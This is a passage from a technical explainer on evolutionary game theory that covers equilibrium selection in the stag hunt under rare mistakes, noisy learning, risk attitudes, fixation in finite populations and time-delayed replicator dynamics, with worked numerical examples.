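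The sum of these chances over all periods is finite if 0.4k ln(1/ε) is greater than 1, and the population then leaves all-stag only a finite number of times. For all-hare the 0.4 becomes 0.6, so departures from all-hare stop at a slightly lower rate of growth. Between the two rates, the population ends up in all-hare permanently. Above the higher rate, it can settle on either outcome, and the probability that it never leaves the first outcome it reaches approaches one as mistakes become rarer.

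Sandholm and Pauzner advise expecting a population's starting point to determine which equilibrium it plays, unless the period of interest is more than exponentially long compared with the size of the population, and few human conventions last that long.

Ellison addresses the problem of waiting by assuming that people mostly deal with their neighbours. Suppose the 100 hunters stand in a circle and each plays only with the person on either side. Because all-hare is risk-dominant, a single neighbour who hunts hare is enough to make hare the better choice. One mistake can therefore spread when everyone else is hunting stag. If the two people next to the hare hunter revise their choices before he corrects himself, they switch to hare too, then their neighbours do, and so on around the circle.

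Moving from all-hare to all-stag is much harder. Two adjacent hare hunters each have a hare-hunting neighbour, so neither wants to change, and the people beside them want to hunt hare too. Mistakes have to break up every such pair before the population can move to all-stag, which takes at least 50 mistakes.

In *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability…*, Ellison (2000) turned this kind of comparison into a general test. The radius of a state is the smallest number of mistakes that can take the population out of that state's basin. The coradius is the number of mistakes needed to reach the state from wherever it is hardest to reach. If the radius is larger than the coradius, the state is stochastically stable, and the expected wait to reach it is of order ε^(−coradius).

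| 100 hunters, running example | Radius of all-hare | Coradius of all-hare | Order of the wait for all-hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone meets everyone | 60 | 40 | ε⁻⁴⁰ |
| Two neighbours on a circle | at least 50 | 1 | ε⁻¹ |

In the circle the coradius stays at 1 however many hunters there are, but this isn't true of every network. In *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games*, Montanari and Saberi find that convergence is fast on poorly connected, low-dimensional networks, such as a circle or a grid, and slow on well-connected ones, such as random networks. A society with many long-distance ties is closer to the uniform case.

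Ellison also refined the coradius to account for intermediate states where the population can settle. In his example, a mouse needs two mutations to become a bat. If an animal with only a flap of skin can survive, the second mutation can come long after the first, and the change happens much sooner than if both had to occur together.

Levin and Loch-Temzelides (2025), in *Symbiosis emergence and abandonment in nature*, apply this to plants that trade carbon for nutrients with fungi in their roots. The plants play a coordination game among themselves, because the trade benefits them only if enough of them take part. Joining and abstaining are equally beneficial over a range of participation between none and all, so nothing reverses chance changes within that range, and they can build up one by one. In the model, plants abandon the partnership and resume it several times, far more often through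 these partial states than directly. A reconstruction of the history of about 3,000 species of seed plants shows the same pattern. Plants can lose the partnership even when keeping it would leave all of them better off.

### When some mistakes are more likely than others

The count of 60 against 40 determines which equilibrium chance favours only if a mistake is equally likely in both states. Bergin and Lipman (1996) question this assumption in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*. If mistakes are really experiments, players in all-stag have little reason to make them because they already earn the highest payoff in the game, while players in all-hare might well experiment in the hope of earning more.

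Their example is a stag hunt with payoffs 8, 0, 4 and 6, whose threshold is also 0.6. Players err with probability ε in all-hare's basin and ε^α in all-stag's. With 100 players, the probability of leaving all-stag is of order ε^(40α), compared with ε⁶⁰ for leaving all-hare. These orders are equal when α is 3/2, and all-stag is stochastically stable when α is larger. If α is 2, the 40 mistakes needed to leave all-stag are as improbable as 80 mistakes at rate ε.

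A constant ratio between the two error rates isn't enough to do this, because one rate has to vanish faster than the other. If players in all-stag are ten times as careful, their 40 mistakes have a probability of order (ε/10)⁴⁰, which still exceeds ε⁶⁰ once ε is below 0.01. Bergin and Lipman prove that if the rates can vanish at different speeds, suitable small mistakes can support any long-run prediction that was possible without mistakes. The selection depends entirely on how error rates are assumed to vary, so a modeller who wants a unique prediction must explain why people make mistakes.

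Eric van Damme and Jörgen Weibull offered such an explanation in 1998. Their players can make fewer errors by taking more care, but care takes effort, so they are more careful where a mistake would lose them more. In the running example, a mistake lowers a player's payoff by 3 in all-hare and by 2 in all-stag. Players are therefore more careful in all-hare, which strengthens the original result. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) attributes this conclusion to the players' attention to payoff losses, not to the effort that care takes. Bergin and Lipman's players instead experiment less when they are doing well, which makes them more careful in all-stag, where they earn more but would lose less by a mistake.

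Mistakes also become less likely as the loss from them grows under a widely used rule called logit choice. A player chooses each strategy with a probability proportional to e^(payoff/η), where η is the amount of noise, so the decline is exponential. To find how hard a state is to leave, one adds up the losses from the mistakes along the way instead of counting the mistakes. From all-hare, the loss starts at 3 and falls steadily to 0 over a distance of 0.6, an area of 3 × 0.6/2 = 0.9. From all-stag, it starts at 2 and falls steadily to 0 over a distance of 0.4, an area of 2 × 0.4/2 = 0.4. All-hare's advantage is therefore 90 to 40, compared with 60 to 40 when mistakes are counted.

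Local interaction also helps protect the result when error rates differ between states. If error rates in all-stag are ε², the single mistake that can start hare spreading around the circle counts as two, but leaving all-hare still takes at least 50 mistakes. Weidenholzer credits In Ho Lee, Adam Szeidl and Akos Valentinyi with the general argument that when a strategy can spread from a small cluster, the details of the noise stop mattering in a large enough population.

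Weidenholzer also describes an objection by Chongmin Kim and Kam-Chau Wong, who add a third strategy that is always the worst choice. Suppose a hunter can set fire to the forest. He gets −900 whatever his partner does, while a partner who hunts stag gets −300 and one who hunts hare gets −600. If one of 100 players does this by mistake in all-hare, stag becomes the better choice for everyone else. Against the other 99 players, hunting stag now earns a total of −300, while hunting hare earns 98 × 3 − 600 = −306. If the hare hunters revise before the arsonist does, the whole population moves to all-stag. This takes one mistake instead of 60, so all-stag becomes the stochastically stable state. On the circle, the mistake affects only nearby players, so in a large population hare hunting spreads back.

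### Learning that is itself noisy

In all these models, players choose well except when they make a rare mistake. Binmore and Samuelson (1994), in *Muddling Through*, consider players who learn badly all the time. Now and then a player compares his recent payoff, which depends partly on luck, with a fixed aspiration. If the payoff falls short, he copies the strategy of somebody chosen at random, with a small chance of copying it wrongly.

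The population needs a copying error only to leave a state in which everyone plays the same strategy, because there is then no one of the other kind to imitate. After that, a run of bad luck among the more successful players can move it to the other equilibrium. This makes the expected wait far shorter. Binmore and Samuelson consider 100 players, an error rate of one in a thousand, and a risk-dominant strategy that becomes the best reply once a third of opponents use it. They put the expected wait at 1.7 × 10⁷² periods in the model of Mailath and colleagues and about 3 × 10⁵ in their own.

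Noisy learning can also change which equilibrium is favoured. At any given mix of strategies, the population is more likely to gain a stag hunter than to lose one if hare hunters give up their strategy more often than stag hunters do. To compare how long the population spends with all stag hunters and with all hare hunters, we take the ratio of these two rates at each mix in between and multiply the ratios together. In a large population, the favoured strategy is the one with the lower geometric average rate of giving up, weighting all mixes equally.

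Suppose, in the running example, that a hunter who earns 5 gives up 1 percent of the time when he reviews his strategy, and that each point he falls short of 5 adds 10 percentage points. Hare hunters give up 21 percent of the time. Stag hunters' rate falls from 51 percent when they are alone to 1 percent when everyone hunts stag. The ordinary average of the stag hunters' rate is 26 percent, which is higher than the hare hunters' 21 percent, as risk dominance suggests. But the geometric average is 20.3 percent, which is lower than 21, so the population ends up in all-stag.

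The outcome depends on the very low switching rates near all-stag. A stag hunter there almost never has reason to give up stag, so the population can hardly begin to move away, even though it has a shorter distance to go. In the model of Mailath and colleagues, enough simultaneous mistakes can take the population across the whole basin in one jump, so only the basin's width matters. Here the population has to move out gradually despite a tendency to return, so the strength of that tendency matters as well as the width.

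The result is sensitive to the rates. If luck or outside events add 2 percentage points to every rate, hare hunters give up 23 percent of the time, stag's geometric average rises to 23.2 percent, and all-hare wins. Binmore and Samuelson prove that an equilibrium that is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant always wins in their model, but when the two criteria favour different equilibria, either can win.

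### Players who seek or avoid risk

The players so far have cared only about average payoffs. Mohammadi and colleagues keep the rare mistakes but give the players an attitude to risk. Each one values an uncertain payoff R at

(1/β) ln(average of e^(βR)),

a formula known as the entropic risk measure. For β close to zero this is about the average payoff plus β/2 times the variance. A player with a positive β therefore likes risk, and one with a negative β dislikes it. A player with β = 0 cares only about the average.

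The two strategies are equally attractive when the share of stag hunters is

(e^(βd) − e^(βb)) / ((e^(βa) − e^(βc)) + (e^(βd) − e^(βb))).

This is the usual threshold with each payoff replaced by its exponential. For the running example it reduces to (e^(3β) − 1)/(e^(5β) − 1), which falls as β rises. If all mistakes are equally likely and the population is large, all-stag is stochastically stable when the threshold is below one half, which happens when β exceeds about 0.164. Under logit choice, which weighs each mistake by the perceived loss in payoff, β must exceed about 0.246.

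| β | Value of an even chance of 5 or 0 | Threshold | Selected if mistakes are equally likely | Selected under logit choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.64 | 0.764 | all-hare | all-hare |
| 0 | 2.50 | 0.600 | all-hare | all-hare |
| 0.1 | 2.81 | 0.539 | all-hare | all-hare |
| 0.2 | 3.10 | 0.478 | all-stag | all-hare |
| 0.3 | 3.36 | 0.419 | all-stag | all-stag |

The second column shows how much risk-seeking this requires. At β = 0.164, a player is indifferent between a certain hare worth 3 and an even chance of 5 or nothing. So when mistakes are equally likely, all-stag wins if the players prefer that gamble to a certain 3, which most people would not. Under logit choice, the players must be even more risk-seeking, because the gamble has to be worth about 3.22 to them.

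Mohammadi and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds whenever one equilibrium has the higher payoff and the other uses the strategy with the better worst case. Every such game has one critical value of β, above which the population selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium. The pattern doesn't hold when one equilibrium has both advantages. With payoffs 4, 1, 0 and 2, for example, a lone stag hunter gets 1 and a hare hunter can get 0, so stag also has the better worst case. The population then selects all-stag whatever its attitude to risk.

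The rule that rare, equally likely mistakes favour the risk-dominant outcome still holds, but it applies to the payoffs as the players value them. A sufficiently risk-seeking population values an uncertain stag so highly that all-stag becomes risk-dominant.

### A single stag hunter in a finite population

Suppose one hare hunter switches to stag by mistake, and nobody makes another mistake until one strategy has taken over. Stag hunting can then spread by luck in a finite population, although it would die out in an infinite population that follows the replicator equation. The chance that it takes over the whole population is its fixation probability.

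The usual model is a process that Patrick Moran described in 1962 and that Martin Nowak and colleagues, among others, later applied to games. At each step, one member of the population reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen member. Sandholm points out that people who copy others in proportion to their payoffs behave in the same way. If the strategies had no effect on fitness, each of the N members would be equally likely to become the ancestor of the whole population, so a neutral newcomer has a fixation probability of 1/N.

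To see whether a stag hunter does better than that, let each player's fitness be 1 + w × payoff, where w is small. This is called weak selection, because the game only slightly affects who reproduces. Let D(i) be stag's average payoff minus hare's when there are i stag hunters. The chance of losing a stag hunter at the next step, divided by the chance of gaining one, is hare's fitness divided by stag's, or about 1 − wD(i).

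For any process that moves one step at a time, the fixation probability of a single newcomer is 1 divided by

1 plus the sum, for k from 1 to N − 1, of the product of the first k of these ratios.

If w is small enough, each product is about 1 − w[D(1) + … + D(k)]. D(1) appears in all N − 1 of these products, D(2) in N − 2 of them, and D(i) in N − i. The fixation probability is therefore about

1 / (N − w × the sum of (N − i)D(i)),

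which exceeds 1/N only if that last sum is positive. In a large population, this condition becomes

∫₀¹ (1 − x)[(a − c)x − (d − b)(1 − x)] dx > 0.

The integral of x(1 − x) is 1/6 and that of (1 − x)² is 1/3, so the condition is (a − c)/6 > (d − b)/3. This means that a − c must be more than twice d − b, or equivalently that the threshold x* must be below 1/3, which is called the one-third rule.

The weight 1 − x is largest when stag hunters are rare, because a newcomer's descendants always have to pass through that stage and most such lineages die out before they become common. With these weights, the average share of stag hunters that the lineage faces is 1/3. The rule therefore tests whether stag is the better choice against a partner who hunts stag one time in three, whereas the test for risk dominance assumes a partner who does so half the time.

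In the running example, with other payoffs unchanged, the threshold is one fifth of the value of a hare. The two tests then divide the possible values into four ranges.

| Value of a hare | Threshold | Lone stag hunter among hare hunters | Lone hare hunter among stag hunters | Risk-dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.67 | Below 1/3 | Better than neutral | Worse than neutral | all-stag |
| 1.67 to 2.5 | 1/3 to 1/2 | Worse than neutral | Worse than neutral | all-stag |
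| 2.5 to 3.33 | 1/2 to 2/3 | Worse than neutral | Worse than neutral | all-hare |
| Above 3.33 | Above 2/3 | Worse than neutral | Better than neutral | all-hare |

A hare worth 3 falls in the third range, where selection works against a newcomer of either kind. With 100 players and w = 0.001, a lone stag hunter has about a 0.94 percent chance of taking over and a lone hare hunter about a 0.99 percent chance, compared with 1 percent for a neutral newcomer. The odds can be far worse under strong selection. If fitness equals the payoff, for example, a lone stag hunter earns 0 and never reproduces.

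The ratio of stag's fixation probability to hare's is the product of all the fitness ratios, about 1 + w[D(1) + … + D(N − 1)]. Every mix now has the same weight, so in a large population a stag newcomer is more likely to take over than a hare newcomer exactly when x* is below one half, which is when stag is risk dominant. If single mistakes keep occurring, but so rarely that each newcomer's strategy takes over or dies out before the next mistake, this ratio also determines how much time the population spends in all-stag and all-hare. In the example with w = 0.001, the ratio is about 0.95, and the population spends 49 percent of its time in all-stag and 51 percent in all-hare.

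## Delays that affect both strategies alike

Hunters often learn late how much each kind of hunting yields. If a village shares out its meat at the end of the season, hunters choosing a method today can judge only by last season's results. A lag that is the same for both strategies doesn't change the two stable outcomes or the threshold between them. But the current share of stag hunters is no longer enough to determine which outcome the population will reach.

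Yi and Zuwang, whom some later papers call Tao and Wang, proposed the basic model in 1997. Players respond to the payoffs of τ time units ago, so the replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x) D(x(t − τ)),

where D is stag's average payoff minus hare's and x(t − τ) is the share of stag hunters τ units ago. The review *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* explains the equation in terms of imitation. The factor x(1 − x) depends on the present share because hunters meet and copy the people around them today. Only their information about payoffs is old.

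### How history decides the outcome

In a population at rest, old payoffs are the same as current ones, so the delay does not change the rest points, which in the running example are still 0, 0.6 and 1. The extremes remain stable and the threshold unstable, but a population close to the threshold leaves it more slowly. A small distance from 0.6 grows at a rate of 1.2 without a delay, but eventually at a rate of only 0.47 with a delay of 2, because players respond to the distance two time units earlier, when it was smaller.

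A delay of τ changes the starting condition. For the first τ units of time, players respond to payoffs from before the start, so predicting the outcome requires the share of stag hunters at every moment in the preceding interval of length τ. Moreira (2011), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Multiplayer Games*, calls these earlier shares the history function. With a delay, a basin of attraction is a set of these histories rather than a range of shares.

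If the share was above the threshold throughout the history, the population moves to all-stag however long the delay is. Stag had the higher payoff throughout that history, so the share rises for the next τ units. That stretch then becomes the new history, which also lies entirely above the threshold, and the argument repeats. In the same way, a history entirely below the threshold leads to all-hare. A delay can change the outcome only when the history, including the starting share, lies partly on each side of the threshold.

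The log-odds of meeting a stag hunter, which change at a rate equal to the payoff difference, make such cases easy to follow. In the running example, the change over the first τ units adds up to

τ × (5 × the average share during the history − 3).

Nothing the hunters do in the meantime can alter this amount.

Suppose a landowner has for many years assigned half the hunters to stag and half to hare. The landowner then lets them choose, and at the same moment a campaign persuades some hare hunters to switch, which raises the share of stag hunters from 0.50 to 0.65. Without a delay, stag now earns more and the population goes to all-stag. With a delay of 2, the hunters are still responding to payoffs from when the share was 0.50, when stag earned 2.5 and hare earned 3. The log-odds fall by 0.5 per unit of time, from 0.62 to −0.38, before the hunters respond to the new payoffs, and the share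 of stag hunters falls to about 0.41.

| Time since the push | Share without a delay | Share with a delay of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| 1 | 0.745 | 0.530 |
| 2 | 0.899 | 0.406 |
| 3 | 0.981 | 0.395 |
| 4 | 0.997 | 0.252 |

From time 2, the population responds to payoffs earned after the push. These favour stag only briefly, because the share of stag hunters stayed above 0.6 for just 0.43 units after the push. The share recovers slightly, to 0.42, and then falls again. After time 2.43, the share has been below the threshold for the whole of the preceding two units, so the population is certain to end in all-hare.

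This campaign would also have failed with a much shorter delay, because the outcome switches from all-stag to all-hare at a delay of about 0.52. With a delay of 2, a single push from 0.50 has to reach almost 0.75 to succeed, and a push to 0.74 fails. After a push to 0.75, the share drops to 0.52 over the first two time units, climbs back over the threshold as the new payoffs take effect, and goes on to all-stag.

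The campaign could also succeed by lasting longer. If it holds the share at 0.65 for two full units, the hunters' whole history is above the threshold when the campaign ends, and stag hunting spreads without further help. When information is delayed, a smaller change that lasts can therefore do more than a larger one that people can abandon at once.

The same lag protects an established stag convention. Suppose 95 percent of the population has hunted stag for a long time, and a sudden scare drives the share down to 0.50. Without a delay, hare then has the higher payoff and the convention collapses. With a delay of 2, hunters still respond to the earlier payoffs of 4.75 for stag and 3 for hare. The log-odds rise from 0 to 3.5 over the next two units, bringing the share to 0.97. The payoffs from just after the scare then reduce it by a fraction of a percentage point, and the population goes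 on to all-stag. A delay of about 0.26 is enough to save the convention here, because stag's past advantage of 1.75 was much larger than hare's past advantage of 0.5 in the landowner's case.

A delay is long or short relative to how fast the population changes. Doubling all the payoffs doubles the speed of change, which has the same effect on the outcome as doubling the delay. In the running example, a delay of 2 is long because a few intruders in a settled population lose half their share in 0.23 to 0.35 time units. A delay of one season would matter little in a village where people change their habits over decades.

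### Delays between play and offspring

*Stability of evolutionarily stable strategies in discrete replicator dynamics with time delay* distinguishes two kinds of delay. With a social delay, as in Yi and Zuwang's model, players imitate others based on old payoffs. With a biological delay, the number of players born now depends on how many parents there were at an earlier time and the payoffs they received then.

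Mittal, Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty (2021), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Delayed Replicator-Mutator Equation*, write both kinds as differential equations for games with two strategies. In their biological version, the present share moves towards the share of stag hunters among the newborn. If a share y of the population hunted stag τ units ago, each of those hunters has offspring in proportion to 5y and each hare hunter in proportion to 3, so stag hunters make up

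5y² / (5y² + 3(1 − y))

of the newborn. This equals y when y is 0.6, so the threshold again stays put.

For the landowner's population, the formula gives a share of 0.45 during the first two units, and births at that share soon undo the campaign's effect. The share of stag hunters drops back below the threshold after about 0.11 units and reaches 0.46 by time 2. A push does less here than under a social delay because a hunter who takes up stag hunting today doesn't add to the births until one delay later.

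### Why delay causes cycles in some games but not in this one

Delays are best known for causing oscillations, as when someone adjusting a slow shower turns the tap too far each way. Yi and Zuwang studied games in which the rarer strategy earns the higher payoff, so that without a delay the population settles at a mixture of the two. They found that this mixture remains stable if the delay is short but becomes unstable if it is long. When too many people use one strategy, others keep switching to it until they learn of its poor payoff, so the population overshoots the mixture, first in one direction and then in the other.

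A two-player stag hunt has no such mixture. When a population is above the threshold, even old information pushes it further up. It may cross the threshold once or twice while it responds to a mixed history, as the population pushed to 0.75 does, but nothing keeps pulling it back towards the middle. Mittal and colleagues confirm that no form of delay they examined produces stable cycles in the stag hunt, as long as strategies are passed on without mutation.

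Cycles do occur with mutation. In one example of a shared delay, the payoffs are 3, 0, 2 and 1, the biological delay is 10, and about nine out of ten offspring take up the strategy their parent did not use. A generation with many stag hunters therefore produces one with many hare hunters, and the share of stag hunters swings around one half indefinitely. Because these cycles require most offspring to adopt the opposite strategy from their parent, they are more a mathematical possibility than a likely feature of real stag hunts.

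In larger groups, unlike in pairs, a population can settle at a stable mixture of participants and people who stay out. This happens in the N-person stag hunt, where a hunt succeeds if at least M of a group's N members take part. Moreira added a shared delay to this game in a thesis at the University of Lisbon and published the work with three colleagues in 2012. In one example, groups have 20 members, a hunt needs at least 10 participants, and each unit contributed returns 15. If the share of participants is above a threshold of about 0.37, the population settles at about 0.67.

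The stable mixture becomes unstable when the delay exceeds π/2, or about 1.57, divided by the rate at which a slightly disturbed population would return to the mixture without a delay. In Moreira's example that rate is about 0.90, so the critical delay is about 1.74. With a longer delay, the population cycles around the mixture. The critical delay can be much longer in smaller groups. In the three-person rowing boat with F = 2.4, the return rate is only 1/9, so the critical delay is about 14.

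To test how much the history matters, Moreira started the population at its mixture with a delay of 2.5 and tried three histories: one that followed the equation without a delay, one that was a small wave around the mixture and one that was completely random. All three led to the same kind of cycle. However, a history strongly biased towards one strategy could force the population to the outcome that strategy favours, whatever the starting share.

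The cycles widen as the delay increases further. In a game with groups of 40, a minimum of 20 and a return of 25, the population settles at its mixture when the delay is half the critical value and cycles when it is one and a half times that value. At ten times the critical value, a downward swing crosses the threshold and participation collapses to zero. The population cannot settle at full participation after an upward swing, because that outcome is not stable in this game.

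According to the thesis, delay can help cooperation in such games, but its results support this only for populations with a favourable history. In a population that starts near the mixture, a long delay eliminates the existing cooperation.

### Newcomers in small populations

The equations above assume a very large population. Mohamadichamgavi and Broom (2024), in *The Impact of Time Delay on Mutant Fixation in Evolutionary Games*, add a shared delay to the Moran process, in which one player at a time reproduces and replaces another. A player's chance of reproducing depends on the payoffs from τ steps earlier. Mohamadichamgavi and Broom start with one stag hunter among hare hunters and assume the population had this composition throughout the preceding τ steps.

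An exact calculation has to track the whole recent history as well as the present number of stag hunters. The number of possible histories grows quickly. A population of 12 with a delay of 9 steps has 160,875 possible states, and the calculation would need an estimated 207 gigabytes of memory. The results for such cases come from simulations instead, with ten million runs for each set of values.

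In their main example, a lone stag hunter earns 0.2 and each hare hunter earns 1.2. A longer delay consistently lowers the stag hunter's chance of taking over. Without a delay, a lucky stag hunter who has several offspring soon benefits from their company. With a delay, the offspring's chances still depend on the payoffs of a time when there was only one stag hunter. If the delay is long enough, the contest ends before the better payoffs ever count. Hare hunters then reproduce six times as readily as stag hunters throughout, and the stag hunter's chance of taking over a population of N players is

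(6 − 1) / (6^N − 1).

| Population | Chance of a neutral newcomer | Chance of a lone stag hunter with a very long delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.0233 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.0039 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.0001 |

In larger populations with these payoffs, the chance is close to zero with or without a delay, so the delay matters little.

Delay also changes how long a successful takeover takes. In a population of five, the average time rises with the delay, peaks at a delay of 12 steps and then falls below its value without a delay. With very long delays, stag hunters never gain an advantage, so the few successful takeovers happen quickly and by chance. Mohamadichamgavi and Broom find that in the snowdrift game, a standard model in which the rarer strategy has the higher payoff, a delay instead helps a newcomer in a small population, because its offspring still benefit from its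 earlier rarity when the strategy is no longer rare.

Delay hinders a lone hare hunter among stag hunters as well as a lone stag hunter among hare hunters. The results above concern only the stag hunter, so they do not show that delay favours hare. In the running example with 100 players and weak selection (w = 0.001), a very long delay lowers a lone stag hunter's chance of taking over from 0.94 to 0.86 percent, and a lone hare hunter's from 0.99 to 0.91 percent. The ratio of the stag hunter's chance to the hare hunter's stays at about 0.95.

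This is because the payoff difference 5x − 3 is linear in x. Without a delay, the ratio depends on the average of this difference over all shares from 0 to 1, which is −0.5. With a very long delay, it depends only on the values at the two ends, where the newcomers start. These values, −3 and 2, also average −0.5. So under weak selection a very long delay makes both conventions harder to displace, but chance still favours the risk-dominant one to the same degree.

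### When the game itself responds late

In the models so far, the payoffs for each pair of choices are fixed and players learn about them late. In other situations, players have current information but the rules respond late to their behaviour. An online platform, for instance, may revise its policies only after observing users for several months. Quetti, Civilini and colleagues (2025) model this as a gradual shift between two games in *Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation*. If the share of cooperators τ time units ago was y, the current payoffs are a weighted average of the two games' payoffs, with weight 1 − y on the first game and y on the second.

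One version starts from a prisoner's dilemma and moves towards a game in which cooperating is better whatever the other player does. Suppose defecting pays 1 more than cooperating in the first game, against either kind of partner, and 1 less in the second. The advantage of cooperating is then

2x(t − τ) − 1,

which is the delayed payoff difference of a stag hunt with a threshold of one half. Neither of the two games is a stag hunt, but the population behaves as if it were playing one, with two stable outcomes and a basin that depends on its history.

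Quetti and colleagues report that delay adds no new kinds of behaviour when more cooperation makes cooperating more attractive. The population still ends with either everyone or no one cooperating. In the case above, however, which outcome the population reaches follows the same rule as in Yi and Zuwang's equation. A population with a poor record of cooperation can therefore fail after a push that would have succeeded if the rules had adapted at once.

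Cycles can appear when more cooperation makes defecting more attractive. In one example, the first game favours cooperation and the second is a prisoner's dilemma. Without a delay, the population settles at about 34% cooperators. If the payoffs were fixed at their values there, the game would be a stag hunt with a threshold of about 34%, and the population would leave that point for all cooperation or all defection. Quetti and colleagues call this a chimera game.

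A rise in cooperation at this point has two opposing effects. It immediately makes cooperating more rewarding, as in any stag hunt, but it also shifts the payoffs towards the prisoner's dilemma, which makes cooperating less rewarding. The second effect is stronger, and it returns the population to the mixture if the payoffs shift promptly. If they shift late, cooperation keeps rising under the old payoffs and then falls too far under the new ones. When the delay exceeds about 4.2, the population keeps cycling around the mixture, and the game changes with it.

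### Benefits that build up and fade slowly

With a fixed delay, only the payoffs of one past moment matter. But many benefits of cooperation accumulate and wear out over time. Bacteria release enzymes that keep breaking down food after the cells that made them are gone, and people build bridges that last for generations. *The Durability of Public Goods Changes the Dynamics* (Brown and Taddei, 2007) models payoffs that depend on the current stock of such a good, which past and present cooperators have produced.

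In the running example, suppose that stag hunters build and repair fences that steer the deer, and that the fences matter more than how many people join today's hunt. Let e be the stock of fences. Stag earns 5e and hare still earns 3. If each stag hunter adds to the stock at rate g and the fences decay at rate u, the model has two equations:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(5e − 3)

de/dt = gx − ue.

Brown and Taddei set the payoff for mutual cooperation to 1 and for mutual defection to 0. They write S for a lone cooperator's payoff and T for a lone defector's, so their first equation has S + (1 − T − S)e in place of 5e − 3.

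If g and u are equal, a population with a constant share x ends up with a stock of x, and the original threshold of 0.6 still applies to populations at rest. Calling the common rate r and solving the second equation gives

e(t) = e(0)e^(−rt) + ∫₀ᵗ r e^(−r(t − s)) x(s) ds.

The stock is thus a weighted average of past cooperation, with older contributions counting for less. The average age of the contributions is 1/r, so the stock closely follows the present share when r = 10 but reflects cooperation from an average of 100 time units ago when r = 0.01.

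A fading memory has much the same effect on a sudden push as a fixed delay. Suppose the landowner's hunters start with a stock of 0.50, in line with their past share, and the campaign raises the share to 0.65. They return to all-hare if the average age of the contributions is more than about 0.65 units, or if a fixed delay is longer than about 0.52. The two kinds of delay differ more in games with a stable mixture, where a long fixed delay makes the population cycle indefinitely. In Brown and Taddei's fading-memory model of the snowdrift game, the oscillations can be large and slow, but they always die out.

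A lack of fences is hard to overcome even with many willing hunters. If the running example starts with no stock and r = 0.1, a population in which 90 percent hunt stag falls to about 35 percent within one unit of time. The hunters have begun to build fences, but hunting stag still yields almost nothing, and most of them stop long before the fences are useful. Brown and Taddei get the same result at this rate with T = 0.5 and S = −0.5, a stag hunt whose threshold is one half. When the stock starts at zero, defectors take over even if 90 percent of the population cooperates at first.

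At the slower rate of 0.01, the stock almost entirely decides the outcome. Brown and Taddei find that defectors win if the stock is below 0.2 and cooperators win if it is above 0.8, whatever the current share of cooperators. Between these values, both the stock and the share matter. The rule has exceptions when one strategy is extremely rare. For instance, raising the stock from 0.2 to one half takes about 47 units of time under full cooperation. Defectors spread in the meantime, but if they start as fewer than roughly one in two thousand players, they remain too rare to stop the recovery.

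Because the stock outlasts the people who created it, a group's current prosperity can be a poor guide to its current behaviour. A group of defectors that has inherited a large stock can do better than a group of cooperators that has inherited none. Brown and Taddei conclude that predicting whether an invading cooperative species can establish itself requires knowing whether it brings its public good with it, as plants may do when they arrive with their own soil.

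### How durability can change the game

The examples so far set production and decay equal, so full cooperation leads to a stock of 1. If the good becomes more durable while production stays the same, full cooperation leads to a larger stock, g/u. In the running example, the threshold for a population at rest becomes 0.6u/g, so halving the rate of decay lowers it from 0.6 to 0.3. If the fences' decay rate, u, is more than 5/3 of each stag hunter's building rate, g, even a population of only stag hunters can't maintain the fences well enough to earn 3 each, and all-hare is the only stable outcome.

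A prisoner's dilemma can turn into a stag hunt in the same way. Brown and Taddei use T = 1.1 and S = −0.5, for which the advantage of cooperating is

−0.5 + 0.4e.

When the good is produced and decays at equal rates, its stock under full cooperation is 1, and a cooperator's payoff is 0.1 lower than a defector's. This disadvantage disappears at a stock of 1.25. Full cooperation can maintain a larger stock than that if the decay rate is less than 0.8 times the production rate, in which case cooperation, once established, and defection are both stable. For a population at rest, the threshold share of cooperators is 1.25u/g, where u is the decay rate and g is the production rate. If the good decays at half the rate it is produced, the threshold is 0.625.

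This works because a larger stock benefits cooperators more than defectors, which is true when T + S is less than 1. In the example, each extra unit of the good is worth 1.5 to a cooperator and 1.1 to a defector. If T were 1.6 instead of 1.1, an extra unit would be worth more to defectors, and cooperating would not be worthwhile however durable the good was.

The result also relies on Brown and Taddei's assumption that payoffs continue to rise in a straight line when the stock exceeds 1. If a second fence adds little to the first, cooperators' payoffs may level off before the stock reaches 1.25, and the game remains a prisoner's dilemma however durable the good is.

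An inherited stock can make a prisoner's dilemma look like a stag hunt for a while. Suppose production and decay are equal again, but a population inherits a stock well above 1.25. Cooperating has the higher payoff at first, so cooperators spread and may almost eliminate defectors. But even full cooperation can maintain a stock of only 1, so the stock shrinks. Once it falls below 1.25, defecting has the higher payoff, and cooperation eventually dies out. If the good is durable, cooperation can take so long to start declining that an observer would see it only spread.

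## Delays that are longer for one strategy

Suppose the children of stag hunters need more training than the children of hare hunters before they can join a hunt. This difference in delay moves the threshold, whereas a shared delay left it in place in both the imitation and the birth models. In the running example, a long enough delay for stag makes all-hare the only stable outcome, but all-stag never becomes the only stable outcome, no matter how long the delay for hare is.

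Long gaps between reproduction and maturity are common in nature. *Compartment model of strategy-dependent time delays in replicator dynamics* (Fic, Bastian and colleagues, 2025) mentions seeds that sprout years after the plant produced them, and a marine midge that takes about 15 or 30 days to emerge but lives for only two hours as an adult. Two ways of life that require different body sizes or skills are likely to have different delays.

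### Why late offspring count for less

The basic model comes from Miękisz and Bodnar (2021), in *Evolution of populations with strategy-dependent time delays*. A payoff is a number of offspring, and offspring inherit their parent's strategy. They join the population τ_S after their parents play if the parents hunt stag, and τ_H after if the parents hunt hare. Adults die at a rate of 1, so one unit of time is an average adult lifetime. If p_S and p_H are the numbers of stag and hare hunters, the running example becomes

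dp_S/dt = −p_S(t) + 5x(t − τ_S) p_S(t − τ_S)

dp_H/dt = −p_H(t) + 3p_H(t − τ_H).

The first term on each right-hand side represents deaths. The second represents newcomers, whose number depends on how many parents there were one delay earlier and on the payoffs those parents received.

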